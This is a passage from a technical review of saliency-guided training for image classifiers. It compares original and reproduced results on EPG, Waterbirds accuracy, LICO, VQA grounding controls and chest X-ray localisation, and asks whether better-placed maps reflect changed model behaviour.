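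R9 bears on the circularity, although Rao and colleagues present it as a way of saving time. They guided B-cos networks at deeper layers and then scored the maps at the input, so the scored map was not the one the loss had acted on. Training ran 1.4 times as fast with guidance at the first of the three intermediate layers and 2.1 times as fast at the last layer, often with little loss in EPG at the input. A network that had only learned to rearrange its last-layer map would not obviously produce better maps at the input too. The two maps still share a network, an attribution method and a metric, so the circularity is weaker but not gone. Sauter and colleagues left R9 out because of the computation it would have required.

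### Networks, layers and the F1 score

The original study's best-known result, reported under R4, is an EPG of 71.7 on VOC, at an F1 of 79.4, for a B-cos network guided with Energy at the input layer. The X-DNN's best EPG was 62.3, at an F1 of 68.9, and the ordinary network's was 55.8, at an F1 of 69.0. B-cos networks also had the highest EPG before guidance and gained the most from it. The same was true in the rerun on COCO.

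The ranking reflects differences in both network and attribution method, since each network was paired with its own method. The input-layer maps of the other two networks are noisy, which Rao and colleagues suspect makes them hard to optimise, and IoU at that layer barely improved. A lower EPG may therefore mean that the ordinary network depends more on the background, or only that input times gradient produces a noisier map for it.

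At the last layer, the differences between networks mattered less. Rao and colleagues report that all three networks improved on both EPG and IoU (R5). Sauter and colleagues confirmed the EPG gains for Energy and L1. With RRR*, their models either did worse than the baseline on both EPG and F1 or improved EPG only by lowering F1.

Only the models that did worse on both scores count against R5, because the claim does not require F1 to stay the same. The original study also found an exception, as last-layer maps showed no notable change with per-pixel cross-entropy. Some of the disagreement over RRR* may come from the reproduction using one guidance weight instead of three. With 10 epochs on COCO, each configuration had about 10 checkpoints, compared with 30 in the original. A weaker or stronger weight might have produced a model that gained EPG with little loss of F1.

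The two studies differ most on R6. Rao and colleagues found that localisation usually improved while F1 fell, but some models improved on both. The clearest examples were two X-DNN models. One gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 of F1, and the other gained 11.9 points of IoU and 1.4 of F1. Some models of the ordinary network also improved on both when guided at the last layer. In the reproduction, the B-cos network improved on both instead, with most of its configurations beating the baseline.

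Sauter and colleagues call R6 partially reproducible. Both studies found that double gains are possible, but the claim about which networks benefit did not hold, because the gains moved from two types of network to the third. This shift may be due to the different datasets, to variation between runs, which can easily reach a point of F1, or to the baselines. The original study chose each baseline from three learning rates, whereas the rerun trained only one baseline per network. If that baseline had not reached its best F1, 10 more epochs could have raised its score with or without guidance. A control with $\lambda = 0$ would show whether the extra epochs alone produced the gain.

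### Few boxes

Bounding boxes cost money to annotate, so Rao and colleagues tested whether guidance works with only a few. With boxes for 1% of the VOC training set (25 images), EPG at the input layer of a B-cos network rose by up to 23.0 points while F1 fell by 0.3. With boxes for 10%, the results were similar to those with full annotation.

The same 25 pictures improved the other metric, IoU, much less. It rose by at most 1.4 points, and that gain came with a 2.5-point drop in F1. The pictures were evidently enough to move the map's energy into the box, but not enough to make the map cover the box.

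VOC has 20 classes, so 25 pictures give the network only a few examples of most of them. The network is unlikely to have learned what is relevant in a sofa or a sheep from so few boxes. It probably learned something more general, such as producing less positive evidence away from the most prominent object. It could also have learned to make maps brighter where objects usually appear. A baseline using maps from other pictures would reveal this, but neither study used one.

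Sauter and colleagues repeated the experiment on COCO and again found gains in EPG at every level of annotation. However, one percent of COCO is about 739 pictures, nearly 30 times the 25 used in the original. They therefore confirmed that a small share of boxes is enough, but did not confirm that 25 pictures are enough.

In their results, EPG rose more and F1 fell more at 10% annotation than the other two levels would suggest. They attribute this to the different dataset, but the guidance weight may also be a cause. Rao and colleagues multiplied the Energy weights by 100 for limited annotation. This keeps the average strength of guidance unchanged when 1% of the pictures are annotated, but makes it ten times as strong as usual at 10%. If the rerun used the same weight at both levels, we would expect a higher EPG and a lower F1 at 10%.

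### Loose boxes and outlines

The evidence for R8 is a test in which enlarged training boxes hurt L1 models but hardly affected Energy models. Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, scored the models with the correct boxes, and found the same pattern for the ordinary network and the X-DNN at the last layer. In the 2024 reproduction, Energy models kept their gains with boxes up to 50% too large, whereas L1 models fell below the baseline on both EPG and F1 when the boxes were 25% too large. This is one of the best supported of the original findings.

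Energy tolerates loose boxes partly because it does not require the map to fill them, and partly because of region size. A centred box that spans two thirds of a picture's width and height covers the whole picture when enlarged by 50% in both directions. The Energy loss is then −1 for every map, so oversized boxes on close-ups do no harm but also give no guidance. The guidance comes from smaller objects, whose enlarged boxes still exclude most of the background. L1, by contrast, pushes every pixel of a fully covered picture towards the map's peak value.

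If a few annotations are enough, it might be practical for researchers to draw outlines instead of boxes. Sauter and colleagues tested this on VOC with a B-cos network guided at the input layer. They compared outlines on 8% of the training pictures, about 200, with boxes on the same share and with boxes on all of them.

They describe the result in two ways. In the results section, they say that both models trained with boxes "perform better" than the one trained with outlines, and that boxes are preferable, not just sufficient, perhaps because boxes include useful local context. In the discussion, they say that outlines give "comparable performance" to the same share of boxes, which makes outlines redundant. The second description is safer for a single run. Under either description, the outlines brought no improvement.

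The scoring may have favoured the boxes. If the comparison used EPG on boxes, as most of the paper does, the models guided by boxes had trained on the same quantity used to rank them. A model guided by outlines with the Energy loss trains in effect on X-SegEPG, so it would have been useful to compare the models on that score too. The strength of guidance also differed, because the listed weight was 0.05 for both 8% and 100% annotation. The fully annotated model therefore received 12.5 times as much guidance on average as the 8% models. The comparison between 8% outlines and 8% boxes does not have this problem.

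### Waterbirds

Accuracy on Waterbirds-100 avoids the circularity of R1 because it depends on the labels, not the maps. Rao and colleagues used boxes for 1% of the training pictures, about 48, and trained networks on two tasks. In the conventional task, the network classifies the bird, and guidance pushes the map into the box. In the reversed task, it classifies the background, and guidance pushes the map out of the box. The table gives percentage accuracy for B-cos networks guided at the input layer. The 2023 figures are averages over four runs (two for the baseline) and are shown with their spread. The 2024 figures come from single runs.

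| Task | Model | Waterbirds on land, 2023 | Waterbirds on land, 2024 | All test pictures, 2023 | All test pictures, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Baseline | 43.4 ± 2.4 | 40.5 | 68.7 ± 0.2 | 65.4 |
| Bird | Energy | 56.1 ± 4.0 | 55.0 | 71.2 ± 0.1 | 72.4 |
| Bird | L1 | 51.1 ± 1.9 | 52.1 | 69.5 ± 0.2 | 70.1 |
| Background | Baseline | 56.6 ± 2.4 | 59.5 | 80.1 ± 0.2 | 83.3 |
| Background | Energy | 62.8 ± 2.1 | 63.1 | 83.6 ± 1.1 | 84.8 |
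| Background | L1 | 58.8 ± 5.0 | 57.2 | 82.2 ± 0.9 | 83.7 |

The Energy model beats the baseline in every column of both studies. For waterbirds on land, it gained 12.7 points in the original and 14.5 in the reproduction. Sauter and colleagues write that guided models improve on the baseline, but in their table for the reversed task, L1 scored 57.2 for waterbirds on land, below the baseline of 59.5. The difference is small for one run on 642 images, and the four original runs had a spread of 5.0 points in the same cell. Neither study gives good evidence that L1 helps in this case.

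The two baselines in each study are the same network. Bird and background always match in the training pictures, so both tasks have the same training labels. On a mismatched test picture, the network's answer is right for exactly one of the two tasks, which is why 43.4 and 56.6 add up to 100, as do 40.5 and 59.5.

Landbirds on water are harder for this network than waterbirds on land, which both papers call the worst group. Rao and colleagues report the accuracy for both groups on the conventional task in their appendix.

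| Network | Training | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | Baseline | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos | Energy, input layer | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| B-cos | Energy, last layer | 41.0 | 53.1 | 71.1 |
| X-DNN | Baseline | 39.8 | 38.6 | 69.1 |
| X-DNN | Energy, input layer | 47.0 | 49.2 | 73.1 |
| X-DNN | Energy, last layer | 42.5 | 54.2 | 71.9 |
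| Ordinary | Baseline | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary | Energy, input layer | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary | Energy, last layer | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |

For the B-cos network guided at the input, accuracy rose by only 3.2 points on the group that was actually worst, and from about 39% to 44% over all mismatched pictures. With L1 at the input layer, accuracy on landbirds on water did not rise (37.0%).

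Sauter and colleagues give no figure for landbirds on water, but we can estimate one from their overall accuracies. The baseline's accuracies on the two tasks add up to 148.7. The mismatched half of the test pictures contributes exactly 50 to that sum, so accuracy on the matched half must be 98.7%. That leaves about 30% for landbirds on water. If the Energy model did equally well on matched pictures, its accuracy on landbirds on water was about 44%. Guidance would then have raised accuracy on this group by about 14 points in the rerun, compared with 3 in the original. Sauter and colleagues describe their results as very close to the original, which is true of the group they report, but their evidence for guidance is stronger overall.

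The largest gain in the appendix was for the ordinary network guided at the last layer, which improved by 16.5 points on landbirds on water and by 7.3 overall. Yet R4 recommends B-cos networks for input-layer guidance because of their EPG. The comparison is indirect because the two results come from different datasets, and Rao and colleagues report accuracy but no EPG for Waterbirds. Still, it does not support the idea that guidance reduces reliance on the background most in the network with the best-scoring maps.

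Guidance did not help everywhere. With both losses, the ordinary network guided at the input layer did worse than its baseline on waterbirds on land. Across both tasks, overall accuracy fell below the baseline in 5 of the 24 guided settings, four of them on the reversed task. The spread between runs was also large in places, up to 10.4 points on landbirds on water. The choice of checkpoint may contribute to this, because Rao and colleagues selected checkpoints by accuracy on validation pictures in which bird and background always match. Even a network that relies on the background does almost perfectly on those pictures.

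Rao and colleagues also show maps whose focus shifts from the scenery to the bird after guidance. Sauter and colleagues picked an image of a waterbird on land at random and saw no notable improvement in its map. They rightly treat one image as inconclusive, but selected examples of success are inconclusive too.

Broader independent tests came after these studies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reimplements and compares a range of methods for correcting shortcuts, including recent explanation-based methods that had not yet had a comprehensive independent test. The comparison uses little data and strong shortcuts.

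### What the rerun can show about region size

Region size cannot by itself produce the gains in EPG, but it affects how large they look. Rao and colleagues plotted their EPG results on an axis from 30% to 90% for VOC and from 10% to 60% for COCO, and COCO's smaller objects probably account for part of that difference.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured an average area fraction of 0.32 on VOC, which allows a rough correction for chance. If the same value applies to the pictures in the guidance study, the B-cos network's EPG of 71.7 becomes about 58 after correction, the X-DNN's 62.3 about 45, and the ordinary network's 55.8 about 35. The ranking stays the same, the differences grow, and the gain from 25 annotated pictures rises from 23 points to about 34. The calculation ignores pictures with several boxes for one class, which would raise the average area. It suggests that the reported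 improvements would remain after correcting for region size.

Neither study shows at which sizes guidance helps. Repeating Sauter and colleagues' plot of EPG against box size for the baseline would have shown whether the gain came from small objects, large ones or both. Later work has kept the averaged score. *How to Probe* (2025) follows the formulation of Rao and colleagues and reports the mean EPG over the whole validation or test set, alongside measures of how compact and complex the maps are.

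Sauter and colleagues repeated the gains on COCO with the same metric, confirming that guided training reliably raises EPG. They did not test what a higher EPG means, and a network that had only learned to produce better-placed maps would repeat the gain as reliably as one that had stopped using the background.

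## Whether the gains survive other tests

If guidance makes a network use the object instead of the background, the benefit should depend on marking the right regions, and accuracy should rise on images with misleading backgrounds. Saliency maps that the training did not optimise should also improve. Researchers have tested all three predictions, and the best-controlled studies found that guidance changed the maps more, and more consistently, than the networks' behaviour.

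### Two failed reproductions of LICO

Guided training raised EPG again when Sauter and colleagues reran it, but not every method meant to improve saliency maps has held up as well. LICO, which Lei and colleagues published in 2023, guides training with language instead of marked regions. It adds two losses that compare the classifier's features with text features from a model such as CLIP. The first makes the similarities between pictures in a batch resemble the similarities between the texts for their classes. The second uses optimal transport to match parts of each picture's features to individual words of the text. Lei and colleagues reported clearer maps and higher accuracy.

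Two teams at the University of Amsterdam tried to reproduce these results and mostly could not. Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility study of "LICO"*, used insertion and deletion scores. The insertion test starts from a blurred picture and sharpens its pixels in order of saliency, so the class probability should rise quickly if the map ranks the important pixels highest. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order, so the probability should fall quickly. The overall score is insertion minus deletion. LICO scored lower than the baseline in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and attribution method. With Grad-CAM on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the baseline scored 54.1 and LICO scored 49.0.

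Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points lower with LICO on the four main datasets. Where the team trained several networks, these drops were no larger than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that LICO does harm. The drop was much larger, from 28.5% to 18.6%, in a test with only 2,500 training images from CIFAR-100, although Lei and colleagues had reported that LICO was especially useful when data were scarce.

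Fletcher and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps with object outlines. The mean IoU over three runs was 0.185 for the baseline and 0.141 for LICO. They did not threshold the maps, so this version of IoU depends on brightness as well as position. A map with a value of 0.2 everywhere on the object and zero elsewhere would score only 0.2, although all its energy is on the object. LICO's lower IoU could therefore mean that its maps were fainter rather than worse placed.

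The second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "Languange-Image COnsistency"* (Bartak, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2024), helps to settle this. It computed the share of the map's energy inside the object's outline, which is X-SegEPG under another name and doesn't depend on overall brightness. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, this share was 0.459 for the baseline and 0.396 for LICO. Both models were tested on the same images and outlines, so region size cannot explain the gap. Accuracy was about the same, at 82.2% and 81.6%.

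Bartak and colleagues also showed a problem with using deletion scores to compare networks. They trained a network on pictures after adding a small red dot to the top left corner of every picture of one class. The network assigned high importance to the dot, and its deletion score for that class was 0.026, against 0.129 overall, where lower is supposed to be better. The score was low because the network relied on this shortcut, so removing a few pixels destroyed the prediction. A good deletion score means that the map identifies what the network uses, even though the network may be using the wrong feature.

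Both teams had to write much of the code because the published code was incomplete, and neither received answers to its questions. Fletcher and colleagues found that the released code reduced the text to a single vector per class, which in their view made the optimal transport loss meaningless. Their own version, written from the paper's description, did not reproduce the gains either. Details missing from the paper may explain part of the failure, so the two studies show only that the paper and the public code are not enough to reproduce the reported results.

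*Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) seems to have no dedicated reproduction. Its method penalises explanations that disagree with prior knowledge, and is much closer to guided training than LICO is. Like the work of Ross and colleagues, it assumes that the explanations are faithful.

### Training on the wrong regions

To test whether marked regions matter, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) trained networks on deliberately wrong ones in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In visual question answering (VQA), a network receives a picture and a question about it. Such networks often guess from the question alone. If most questions about the colour of a dog had the answer "brown" in training, a network could score well without using the picture. The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this guessing because common answers in its training set differ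 from those in its test set.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy on this test set by 8 to 10 points. Both use the gradient of an answer's probability to measure how sensitive the answer is to each region of the picture. HINT trains the network to rank the regions as people did. SCR penalises the network if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with random importance scores and with inverted ones, which favoured irrelevant regions. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over five runs. In the VQAv2 dataset, training and validation questions have similar answers.

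| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Marked by people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, new every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CPv2 the choice of regions made no measurable difference. Networks trained on human regions and those trained on irrelevant or random regions were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions.

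Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss works as a regulariser, stopping the network from fitting the training answers too closely. Accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. They also replaced the region-based loss with one that uses no regions and pushes the score of every possible answer, correct or not, towards zero. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training set, this loss gave 48.9% accuracy on the test set.

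The human regions had some effect on which parts of the image influenced the networks' answers, but this better grounding brought no extra accuracy on the test where it was supposed to help. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often the most influential region for a correct answer lay outside the three regions that people considered most relevant. This happened less often with human regions than with irrelevant or random ones, but still happened for 70% of correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR.

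Two years later, Ying, Hase and Bansal reached a more favourable result in *VisFIS* (2022), which combines several objectives based on human regions. On CLEVR-XAI, the computer-generated scenes of Arras and colleagues, accuracy exceeded that of the best baseline trained without human regions by 1.1 points on ordinary test questions and by 4.7 points on questions from a shifted distribution. With a second network, LXMERT, the gains were 0.5 and 1.1 points. The improvements disappeared when random regions replaced the human ones, so the choice of regions can matter, at least in combination with suitable objectives.

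The 2020 result applies only partly to image classifiers. In visual question answering, the shortcut is in the question, so anything that weakens the link between question and answer can help, whichever part of the picture the network is trained to use. An image classifier's shortcut is in the picture itself, so although general regularisation may still improve accuracy, there is no obvious reason it would make the classifier favour the bird over the water.

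The Waterbirds results support this distinction. Rao and colleagues found that guiding a B-cos network towards the bird made it label more waterbirds on land correctly, while guiding it towards the background made it label fewer correctly. Regularisation alone cannot easily explain these opposite effects. However, the background was itself the shortcut, so the comparison does not show what guiding the network towards an arbitrary region would do.

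*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) contains a design for this missing control. It uses handwritten digits with a decoy square in the corner and three kinds of mask. The correct mask covers the square, the incomplete one covers only its lower half, and the arbitrary one marks pixels that belong to neither the digit nor the square. A guidance study on photographs could run a similar control by moving each box to a random position without resizing it, which would keep the area fraction $a$ the same.

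### Penalising the map or changing the picture

VisFIS uses a marked region both to penalise the saliency map and to train on pictures with parts removed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel separated these two uses in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the most thorough test so far of whether guidance changes a classifier's behaviour. They pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures, onto photographs from CIFAR-10. The classifier has to name the item of clothing, whose exact outline is known.

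They added one of three shortcuts to the training pictures: a coloured square in the top left corner, a background category that went with the clothing class, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the pictures. One test set kept this correlation, and the other used random shortcuts, which match the class 10% of the time when there are ten classes. Each version had 20,000 training pictures and 5,000 pictures in each test set.

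The four objectives use the outline as follows.

| Objective | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | give the correct label when it sees only the object on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | give all classes equal probability when the object is covered |
| Invariance | keep the saliency map from highlighting pixels outside the object |
| Alignment | make the saliency map resemble the outline mask, as measured by cosine similarity |

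Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the pictures that the network sees; Invariance and Alignment act on its map. Invariance is particularly relevant because it is almost the same as the Energy loss. Let $\tilde A$ be the absolute values of the map divided by their sum. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Inv}} = \sum_{h,w}(1-M_{hw})\,\tilde A_{hw} = 1-\sum_{h,w}M_{hw}\,\tilde A_{hw}$$

The last sum is the share of the map's energy on the object. Apart from the constant, the loss differs from Energy only in taking the absolute value of negative values, which Energy drops. Dembinsky and colleagues also used this share, which they call importance mass, as their main measure of the finished maps.

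The two map penalties raised importance mass by up to 14 percentage points on average but accuracy by at most 1.6. Sufficiency improved the maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Its gains were clearest for the coloured square and for strongly correlated backgrounds. A plain background removes both shortcuts but leaves the colour cast on the object, and Sufficiency helped less with that cast. None of the objectives helped notably when the training pictures contained no shortcut.

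These accuracy gains are biased upward because, for each objective and setting, the main results use whichever of five guidance weights gave the highest accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts. Even with this selection, the map penalties improved accuracy little. A stronger penalty might have changed behaviour more, but the smallest weight already changed the maps, and larger weights added little.

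Accuracy is an indirect measure of what a network uses, so Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on the object without the shortcut and on the shortcut without the object. Accuracy on the first minus accuracy on the second measures how much more a network relies on the object than on the shortcut. The unguided ResNet-18 relied more on the coloured square than on the clothing at every correlation strength. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing most reliably. Invariance and Alignment did so in some settings, but their effects were smaller and less consistent.

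### Maps that the training did not optimise

The map penalties acted on plain gradients during training. Dembinsky and colleagues then tested the networks with six explanation methods. The improvement held up well with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the picture. It was weaker and less consistent with occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the picture and measure how the class score changes.

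This difference matters because hiding part of a picture tests the network's response directly. If the penalty had made the network ignore the background, hiding the background should have had little effect, and the occlusion maps should have moved onto the object as clearly as the gradients did. Resolution may explain some of the gap, because LIME and SHAP score whole patches, and a patch that crosses the object's outline puts part of its energy outside the object even when it marks the right place.

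*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* also measures fidelity, or how well a map identifies what the network uses. The test removes pixels from the highest saliency to the lowest, then repeats this in the opposite order. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. Fidelity did not improve along with accuracy or the preference for the object. With a 95% correlation between background and class, Sufficiency raised both, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods.

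In one case with the coloured square, training with all four objectives raised accuracy, made the network rely more on the clothing than on the square, and moved the maps onto the clothing, but fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour did. The unguided network had a high fidelity score because it relied on the square and its maps correctly showed this, much as happened with the red dot in the LICO study. Fidelity is therefore useful for checking whether a map can be trusted, but not for deciding which of two networks relies on more appropriate features.

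This study used synthetic pictures and penalised only plain gradient maps. Rao and colleagues obtained their best EPG scores with B-cos maps, which summarise the network's whole computation for a picture, whereas a gradient describes only its response to very small changes. Penalising a B-cos map could therefore have more effect on the network's behaviour, but nobody has yet run the full set of tests on B-cos networks. In ordinary photographs, too, a map can look right while the network still uses the background. *Lost in Context* (2024) gives an example in which the map for a sofa lies on the sofa, but the lakeside around it influences the prediction.

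### Localisation and accuracy on shifted X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues had found a similar separation in medical images in an earlier study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). They built two chest X-ray tasks, each with a shortcut that reverses between training and test. In the first task, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital collection and 10% from another, and the test set reversed these proportions. In the second, the model had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

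They compared five ways of using a mask. GradMask and RRR, the method of Ross and colleagues, penalise gradients outside the mask. The simplest alternative trains the classifier on pictures with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff gives the network both the original and the shuffled picture and penalises differences between the internal features they produce. An adversarial version trains a second network to distinguish the two sets of features, and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable.

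The table gives averages over ten runs. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the scores separate patients with the finding from those without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. IoU compares the mask with an equal number of the highest-valued pixels from an Integrated Gradients map.

| Training | Enlarged heart, AUC | Enlarged heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
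| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest AUC and the lowest IoU. GradMask had one of the two highest IoU values. Its AUC was well above the baseline's but no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between AUC and IoU across runs on the X-ray tasks and came to doubt that saliency maps can be used to diagnose whether a network will generalise.

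The evidence for this is weaker on the enlarged hearts, where the three methods that raised AUC also had the three highest IoU values in the table. But that pattern depends on the attribution method. With plain gradients or occlusion, the network trained on shuffled backgrounds had a slightly lower IoU than the baseline, even though it had the highest AUC.

Region size makes the pneumonia result harder to interpret. If the boxes covered about a tenth of the image, the same number of pixels chosen at random would have an IoU of about 0.05. Most methods would then have scored close to chance, and such low scores can hardly show which network localises better. The IoU values for the two tasks are not comparable either, because the heart task used one large circular mask that excluded the edges of the image. Viviano and colleagues limit their conclusion to small samples and large shifts, and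 point out that a shortcut can also lie inside the mask.

Their results agree with those of Dembinsky and colleagues that exposing the network to pictures without a usable background can help. ActDiff and training on shuffled backgrounds both do this, as Sufficiency does, and both raised AUC on both tasks. The same exposure can reduce performance when there is no shortcut to correct. On versions of the datasets without the shift, ActDiff reduced AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia, whereas GradMask stayed within 0.01 of the baseline.

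### Higher precision on chest X-rays in 2026

Faruqui and Dubey recently reported a large gain in localisation with little change in classification. They trained four networks on VinDr-CXR, a set of 15,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' boxes for 14 findings. An X-ray can show several findings, so they computed a separate Grad-CAM map for each finding and compared it only with that finding's boxes. "Saliency precision" here is EPG, the share of the map's total energy inside the boxes. Micro-F1 is the F1 score over the pooled decisions for all findings.

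| Network | Saliency precision, baseline | Saliency precision, guided | Micro-F1, baseline | Micro-F1, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The guided figures are for the highest of ten guidance weights. The lowest weight, a tenth as large, already produced most of the gain in precision, with EfficientNet-B1 reaching 0.553. Each configuration was trained only once. Across the ten guided settings, a network's micro-F1 varied by 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as the largest difference in the table between a baseline and its guided version. The changes in F1 could therefore be fluctuations of this kind, but the improvement in precision is far too large to be one.

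The maps did not always reach more of the findings when precision rose. For ViT-B/16, precision rose more than tenfold, but the share of boxes containing at least a small bright area rose only from 53.9% to 54.8%. Guidance helped least where a box was far smaller than a Grad-CAM cell, as in some cases of pulmonary fibrosis and pleural thickening. There, the score can be near zero even when the map is visibly close to the right structure. With Swin-B, some of the map's energy for enlarged hearts fell on the black border that pads the image to a square.

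The training and test X-rays came from the same collection, so any shortcut probably worked in both. A stable F1 therefore cannot show whether guidance changed the image features the networks used or only their maps. Testing the same networks on X-rays from another hospital, ideally with a reversed correlation like the one Viviano and colleagues constructed, could show which happened. Faruqui and Dubey do not claim that the better maps reflect causal reliance on the findings, and they plan to test other attribution methods.

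### Where guidance made networks more robust

Map penalties have changed behaviour in some controlled tests. In the clearest one, Viviano and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a picture contained one or two crosses. Each picture also contained a small box whose position indicated the correct answer in training and the wrong answer in the test. The baseline learned to use the box, and its test AUC fell to zero. GradMask and RRR both prevented this, although their training was unstable and they never reached the best possible performance. AUC and IoU rose together on this task.

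The box was always outside the marked region and did not overlap the crosses, so a penalty outside the mask targeted exactly the spurious cue. The grey patch in Ross and colleagues' digit experiment was also outside the marked region, as is most of the scenery in Waterbirds, where both guidance studies found higher accuracy. In hospital X-rays, however, differences in exposure or contrast can affect every pixel, including those in the marked region. A model could then rely entirely on the shortcut and still produce a map confined to that region.

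In Dembinsky and colleagues' tests with a colour cast, cutting out the object worked less well. Invariance and Alignment became more competitive with Sufficiency, but their gains remained small. They also point to work on locating crack tips in materials, where the target for the map came from the physical stress field around the crack instead of a person's outline. They consider map penalties useful when the target reflects the real causes of the label, as it does in that work. A bounding box records where an object is, which is often a much poorer guide to what a classifier needs.

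### When the object is not enough

The survey on real and toy cars by Sauter and colleagues raises the question of whether evidence should lie only on the object. Seeing the whole picture mostly corrected people's mistakes. When asked what had mainly guided their decision, people named the object alone just 24% of the time. Those who answered wrongly had mostly relied on features of the car itself.

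The size of the effect depends on what each of the 110 responses covered. If each covered all six pictures, there were 660 judgements, and the 99 changes of mind affected 15% of them. Accuracy improved consistently across the pictures (p = 0.007 in a paired test), but the test compares only six hand-picked pictures. Sauter and colleagues acknowledge that having so few pictures and participants may have biased the result.

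The survey also tested people, not networks, so it cannot show how much context a classifier needs. It does show that a crop can lack information needed for the correct answer. For example, a toy car and a real one may look nearly identical up close, but the hand or road beside the car reveals its size. Sauter and colleagues ask why a network should be confined to the object if people can decide for themselves when to use the context. But an ordinary classifier learns whatever predicts the label, and it cannot learn from Waterbirds-100 that the water will stop being informative.

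Medical images raise the same problem with higher stakes. Radiologists commonly judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest. A network that did the same would need evidence from well outside a box drawn around the heart. EPG would count that evidence as an error, and the Energy loss would train the network to stop showing it in its explanations.
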